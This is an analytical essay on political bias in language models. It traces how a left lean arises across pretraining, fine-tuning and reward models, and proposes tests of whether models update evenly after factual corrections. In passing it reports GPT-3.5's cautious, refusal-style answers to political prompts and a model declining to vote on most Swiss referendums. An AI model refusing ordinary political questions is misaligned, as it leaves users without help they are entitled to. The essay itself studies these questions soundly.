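Political bias is hard to measure in base models. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), base Llama and OLMo models did not answer "yes" or "no" when given only the question. With a prompt format that produced answers, base Llama 3.1 8B favoured "yes" on all but one question, while OLMo mostly favoured "no". A model that always answers "yes" will get a centrist score on a questionnaire with balanced wording.

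Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave base and chat versions of three model families the same policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. Most of the base versions landed near respondents who identified with neither party. The chat versions were 1.0 to 3.4 points further left, close to strong Democrats, whose average was −3.06 in the 2022 survey. The researchers conclude that the lean comes mainly from tuning rather than pretraining.

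The researchers asked each question with the answer options in both orders, and excluded a fourth model family because its base version always picked the first option. Reversing the order would not reveal whether a model prefers the word "support" wherever it appears, which could also explain why the base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers. Because the study compared only the first and last versions of each model, it cannot separate the effect of training on example answers from that of preference tuning.

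### One model followed through its training

OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a closer look because its developer has published both its training data and its intermediate versions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples of the text from each stage:

| Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
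|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Tuning text contains less political content than pretraining text, but that content is much more one-sided. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher.

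Ceron and colleagues also tested each version of the model on 239 statements from European voting guides, covering eight policy issues. The base model already leaned the same way as the tuned versions, though more weakly, and on two issues its stance was not statistically significant. Its stances correlated with those in its pretraining text at 0.91 to 0.92. After the model was trained on example answers, its stances correlated with those in that stage's data at 0.96.

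These correlations cannot identify which text mattered, although they appear to strongly support the pretraining explanation. Each one rests on only eight issues, and the pretraining collections of three unrelated model families correlated with one another at an average of 0.96, so a model would match another family's training text almost as well as its own.

Ceron and colleagues seem to disagree with Aldahoul and colleagues about whether the lean begins in pretraining, but both results would fit a weak early lean that tuning strengthens. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers per statement, including answers to negated and reversed wordings, so they could detect a lean too weak to show up in a smaller test. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) describes a similar increase in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The share of bias it measured, which does not separate left from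 right, rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ran the tuning stages themselves, which makes their evidence about causes stronger. They fine-tuned separate copies of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two sets of example answers, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant answers supported the position in question. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca instead raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15 and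 left the probability of a neutral answer almost unchanged.

The researchers attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's habit of giving cautious, refusal-style answers. If they are right, one developer's rules about politics can affect a second developer's model when it is trained on answers from the first developer's model. An audit of only the second developer's rules would miss this cause.

Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances much less, an effect Bhatia and colleagues call minimal. Some shifts were larger, such as on climate change, where the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another. The researchers think the effect was limited because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually differ in style rather than political position.

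### Why a lean in the judgements is not enough

Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges. Fulay and colleagues used three publicly available reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The researchers then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the political content they could find. The left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Both groups of reward models, however, favoured right-leaning statements on taxes.

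The left lean in this result may come from pretraining data rather than honesty, although the result is used to argue that honest models must lean left. All of the new reward models started from Pythia base models. Pythia's pretraining text had 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, the highest ratio among the pretraining collections that Ceron and colleagues examined. However, a Pythia base model had no significant stance on four of their eight issues, so this explanation is also uncertain.

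Reward models can inherit values from the models they are built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom". A Gemma-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its top scores to "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models. Neither word is specific to the left or the right, but the result means that a lean in a reward model is not proof that human judges put it there.

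Even a clear political lean in a reward model would not by itself make a chat model more responsive to progressive corrections. In the standard theory of preference tuning, which Christian and colleagues set out, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. For a progressive and a conservative answer to the same question, this means:

ln(odds after tuning) = ln(odds before tuning) + *β* × (progressive reward − conservative reward)

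Here the odds are those of the progressive answer, and *β* sets how strongly the rewards count. Suppose that the reward model always prefers the progressive answer by enough to add 1.39 (ln 4) to the log-odds. Before tuning, the model gives each answer half the time, and a sound correction in either direction shifts its log-odds by 1.39. The table shows the probability of the progressive answer:

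| | No correction | Progressive correction | Conservative correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| After tuning | 80% | 94% | 50% |

Tuning moves the baseline stance to the left, but each correction still shifts the log-odds by 1.39. The tuned model moves 30 percentage points for conservative corrections but only 14 for progressive ones, because it has more room to move right.

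Preference tuning would make the model respond more strongly to progressive corrections only if a correction changed the gap between the two rewards, and a progressive correction changed it more. That could happen if judges preferred the assistant to concede to a progressive user but politely rebut an equally good correction from a conservative. Researchers cannot detect this from scores for isolated statements or single words. They would have to score whole exchanges, with the assistant conceding in one version and holding firm in the other.

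### When the judgements do differ politically

Bhatia and colleagues tested what preference tuning does when the judgements clearly favour one political stance. For 9,453 prompts, they generated one answer supporting a position and one opposing it, then labelled either all the supporting answers or all the opposing ones as preferred.

The outcome depended on the tuning method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised one Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers supported it. When the labels were reversed, the model, which had rarely opposed immigration before, moved only part of the way toward opposition. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model and penalises large departures from the starting model, had almost no effect in either case. Mirrored judgements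 can therefore have unequal effects under DPO, which more easily strengthens a stance the model already takes than introduces a new one.

That is an asymmetry in how models respond to training, and it may not carry over to conversation. Results from models that Kabir and colleagues made right-leaning with right-wing preference data suggest that it might. In those models, 62% of left-wing stances were unstable under argument, compared with 32% of right-wing ones. In the left-leaning models, right-wing stances were less stable, so the preference data may have switched which side's stances were easier to change. But the percentages for the right-leaning models imply only about 38 stances, 13 of them left-wing, so chance could explain much of the difference.

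### Differences in moral weights

Training might also affect pass-through by changing how much weight a model gives to different moral concerns. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. He compared their 0-to-4 ratings with those of a nationally representative US sample in a 2015 study.

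On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of the more conservative concerns of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

These weights could make a model's updates asymmetric if evidence about loyalty or authority more often supports conservative conclusions. But Kirgis measured how wrong the models judged each act to be, not whether those judgments changed. The study is also small, with an average of about 17 descriptions for each of the seven categories and only one human survey for comparison.

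Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings. Kirgis considers this consistent with an effect of tuning, though his study cannot show where in training the differences arose. He suggests that training models to be honest may explain part of the loyalty result, since loyalty to a group often conflicts with telling the truth.

### The deciding experiment

A researcher could locate the source of the asymmetry by giving the same balanced set of factual corrections to the base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of one model. OLMo 3 is a good candidate because all three versions are available.

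The base version may not respond to a chat message, so the researcher could write each item as a document instead. The document would begin with a few completed examples on non-political subjects, then present the policing case with its value premise, the mistaken claim about deaths and the correction, and end with an unfinished recommendation. The researcher would give the same document to all three versions and compare the probabilities each assigns to "keep the patrols" and "end the patrols". The tuned versions should also get the items as ordinary chat messages, in case the document format bypasses habits they learned as assistants.

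The possible results would point to different causes:

| Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-tuned | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Same | Same | Pretraining text |
| None | Asymmetry | Same | Example answers |
| None | None | Asymmetry | Preference judgements |
| Weak asymmetry | Stronger | Same or stronger | Pretraining text, strengthened by tuning |

Noise could make the base model look more even-handed than it is. If it answered at random half the time, a true asymmetry of 0.10 would appear as 0.05, and the researcher would need about 500 pairs to detect it instead of about 125. The researcher could test how well each version updates in general by giving it corrections on non-political subjects. If the base model barely responds to those either, the absence of a political asymmetry is little evidence that it is even-handed.

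The asymmetry may also begin at an earlier stage than the one where it appears. Fine-tuning might only teach the model to express a preference it had already learned. Researchers could check this by applying the same tuning to two different base models, as Christian and colleagues did with reward models. If the asymmetry then differed between the two models, pretraining would be the more likely source.

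The researcher could also tune three copies of one base model on exchanges in which the assistant receives a sound political correction. In the preference data for the first copy, judges would always favour conceding. For the second, they would favour conceding to progressive corrections and resisting conservative ones, and for the third, the reverse. If the asymmetry followed the judgements while the baseline stance stayed about the same, this would show that preference tuning can produce it. The researcher could test the effect of rules similarly, by adding and removing an instruction to treat both sides evenly.

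Pretraining text is the hardest cause to test because it requires training a model from scratch on a different mix of text. A small model might be affordable to train but too weak to use a correction properly. The Grokipedia experiment avoided this expense by starting with models that had already learned to debate, so it cannot show where their original preference came from.

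## What the asymmetry means for claims of political neutrality

Developers, governments and journalists mostly judge a model's political neutrality by its first answers. A model can do well on such tests and still respond unevenly when users correct it, so a good score is evidence only that its first answers are neutral.

### Three standards of neutrality

People who call a model neutral may have any of these standards in mind:

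- **Baseline balance:** the model favours neither side before anyone pushes it.
- **Equal movement:** comparable pushes from the two sides move the model equally far.
- **Proportional movement:** the model moves as far as the evidence justifies.

Suppose that four models estimate the probability that ending the police patrols would save lives. A user then supplies a table of deaths that is four times as likely to appear if its result is right as if it is wrong:

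| Model | Before | After a table showing a rise in deaths | After a table showing a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 90% | 37% |
| D | 50% | 80% | 20% |

Model A is balanced at baseline but moves three times as far in the progressive direction as in the conservative one. Model B is balanced and moves equally in both directions, but only because it ignores both tables. Model C leans progressive but updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires, multiplying or dividing its odds by four, so its movement is equal in log-odds but unequal in percentage points (20 and 33). Model D meets all three standards.

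Equal movement and proportional movement also conflict when one side's correction is better supported, because proportional movement then requires the model to move further for that side. Proportional movement is the hardest standard to apply because the tester has to know how strong the evidence is, and the two sides often disagree about that.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their models

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair address the same topic from opposing political perspectives. For example, one might ask the model to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and the other for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing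 views.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The comparison slightly favours Claude because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt (standing instructions) that asked for even-handedness, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

According to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*, a news item on the company's April 2026 update, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.7 95%. Anthropic also reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions.

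In the paired-prompt test, the model answers each prompt only once, so the test does not measure how the model revises an answer after a correction. Anthropic lists this among the test's limitations. The April update included longer conversations, but they simulated influence operations to test whether an attacker could steer Claude into helping with propaganda.

Grading for even-handedness could also conflict with updating in proportion to the evidence. If one side of a dispute has better evidence, an accurate model may lose marks for supplying stronger evidence to that side. Graders also apply different standards of even-handedness. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A grader that makes this mistake would judge updating poorly, since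 a model can thank a user for a correction without changing its conclusion.

OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts. OpenAI (2025), in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, took 100 topics and wrote five questions on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 then graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
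- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The grader combined these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses presumably have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of political responses.

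OpenAI's comparison of differently worded prompts comes closest to testing equal movement. Its models were more biased after charged liberal prompts than after charged conservative ones. These prompts used loaded language, as in the experiments by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, and did not correct any facts. A higher bias score does not show which way an answer moved, since the model could have amplified the user's slant or dismissed it. OpenAI found that dismissal was rare, so amplification is more likely.

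This test also does not measure whether a model revises its conclusions after a correction. A model that politely rejected every sound conservative correction might still score well, partly because the test does not count factual disagreement as dismissing the user.

### The federal rule on ideological neutrality

The US government has made political neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles.

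The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

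In the order, truth-seeking is closest to proportional movement, and ideological neutrality is closest to baseline balance. The order does not mention equal movement. Its ban on encoding judgments covers only intentional acts, so it might not apply to an asymmetry that a model picked up from its training text without anyone intending it. The exception for judgments that users prompt might allow a model to adopt each user's politics.

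On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued a memo on carrying out the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report violations. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

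Agencies must ask each vendor for a usage policy, summary documents about the model, user guidance and a channel for complaints. They can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as the memo's example of a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A vendor could therefore supply scores like Anthropic's without showing how its model updates its conclusions.

As of October 2026 the order and the memo remained in force, but agencies were applying them differently. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the two principles in May, and the Pentagon issued its own guidance in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, compliance is mandatory under the Pentagon guidance, which includes contract language that officials can adapt. Contractors have 15 business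 days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, moved away from the order's wording. Its new contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) found that some commenters on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work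 in practice.

These rules are badly suited to finding directional asymmetry. The Pentagon's notices concern particular outputs, but a model may have good reason to reject a single correction, so detecting an asymmetry requires comparing many matched conversations. The GSA's test for unsolicited content would also miss conclusions that a model gives when a user asks for them.

### What audits of first answers find

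In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions that researchers had designed, and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The percentages below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*:

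| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5's one exclusively right-leaning answer made up 3% of its total, so the test had about 30 questions. The difference between Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% is therefore a single answer.

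A Google spokeswoman told the Post that the company designs Gemini to give balanced responses that favour no ideology. Anthropic's spokesman said that the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. OpenAI, DeepSeek, Gab and Grok's developer had not responded when the article first appeared.

The word limit had a large effect. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, reports a repeat of the test on two of the models. The Post had also told them to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell as the post's author removed these conditions:

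| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No style instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No style instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

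An answer can mention both sides and still favor one, however. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, newer models from the same companies as the models they judged, rescored the answers to the remaining questions. They rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's as showing at least some preference for the left. The repeat gives good reason to doubt the size of the Post's figures, but it still showed a left-leaning baseline.

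Like Hagendorff, The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions conflict with the scientific consensus, so a model that follows the evidence may look one-sided in such a count.

Audits can also rank companies differently. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Stanford-led study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. On average, they rated DeepSeek's models as close to neutral and xAI's as the second most left-leaning. In the Post's test a year later, DeepSeek's model was the second most one-sided and xAI's Grok gave the most right-leaning answers. The companies had released new models in the meantime, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

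A Swedish study found little party lean in most of the six models it tested. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that researchers gave the models 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues, which produced just over 148,000 texts. The tasks included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral toward a proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions in Sweden's 2026 election.

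A preprint study found that the models favoured no single party and often took positions near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT mostly wrote neutral and balanced texts, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

GPT's neutrality in Sweden is compatible with its 80% in the Post's test, because the Swedish tasks were different and didn't have the Post's 30-word limit, and because the political middle differs between the two countries. For example, GPT-5.5 supported single-payer healthcare in the Post's test, which counts as left-wing in the United States but is much less divisive in many other countries.

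The Swiss study *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* shows that the measured lean can depend on the questions even within one country. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates, models agreed most with left-wing parties. When eight of the models voted on real referendums, they agreed most with centrist parties. Their average agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was 6 points lower.

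Part of this change comes from the answer format, because Smartvote has four options and a referendum has two. Some models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the outcome in 97.9% of the referendums, all of which had taken place by March 2026. If centrist parties usually win these votes, a model that had memorized the outcomes would look centrist.

### What an updating test would add

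All of these audits measure a model's first response to a prompt. The Chalmers researchers plan to study longer conversations, in which a user's earlier messages could affect later answers. That study would test updating only if some of the messages contained comparable corrections in both political directions.

With such corrections, GPT-5.5 might turn out to be even-handed and Gemini 3.1 Pro might not. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests testing whether models can follow evidence and logic equally well on both sides, since such a failure would be harder for users to notice than a one-sided answer.

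Models that avoid taking positions are harder to test. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the Swiss referendums in the main version of that experiment. Anthropic trains Claude to discuss controversial topics without taking sides, so Claude may not state a conclusion that a correction could change. A tester might need to state a value premise to get a recommendation from either model.

### The danger of training for equal movement

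If developers trained models to close the gap between the two directions, a model could pass without getting any better at weighing evidence. Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of sound and unsound corrections. A model changes its conclusion after 80% of the sound progressive corrections but only 50% of the sound conservative ones, and after 10% of the unsound corrections from either side. It therefore changes its conclusion 45% of the time in the progressive direction and 30% in the conservative direction. Three different changes would close that gap:

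| Model | Sound progressive | Sound conservative | Unsound progressive | Unsound conservative | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 15 points |
| Ignores more good progressive evidence | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Accepts more bad conservative evidence | 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| Accepts more good conservative evidence | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

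Only the last change improves the model, but a score based on the overall gap would improve equally with all three. Removing the unsound corrections from the test would not solve the problem, because the model that ignores more good progressive evidence would still pass, and so would one that accepted every correction.

Making the model less likely to change its conclusions may also be the easiest way to close the gap. Shapira and colleagues found a link between deferring to users and following reliable sources, so a developer that penalised a model for yielding too readily to progressive users could make it less likely to accept their sound corrections.

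A safer approach is to reward the model for using sound corrections and resisting unsound ones, whichever side they favour. The developer can then measure the gap between the two directions on questions not used in training.
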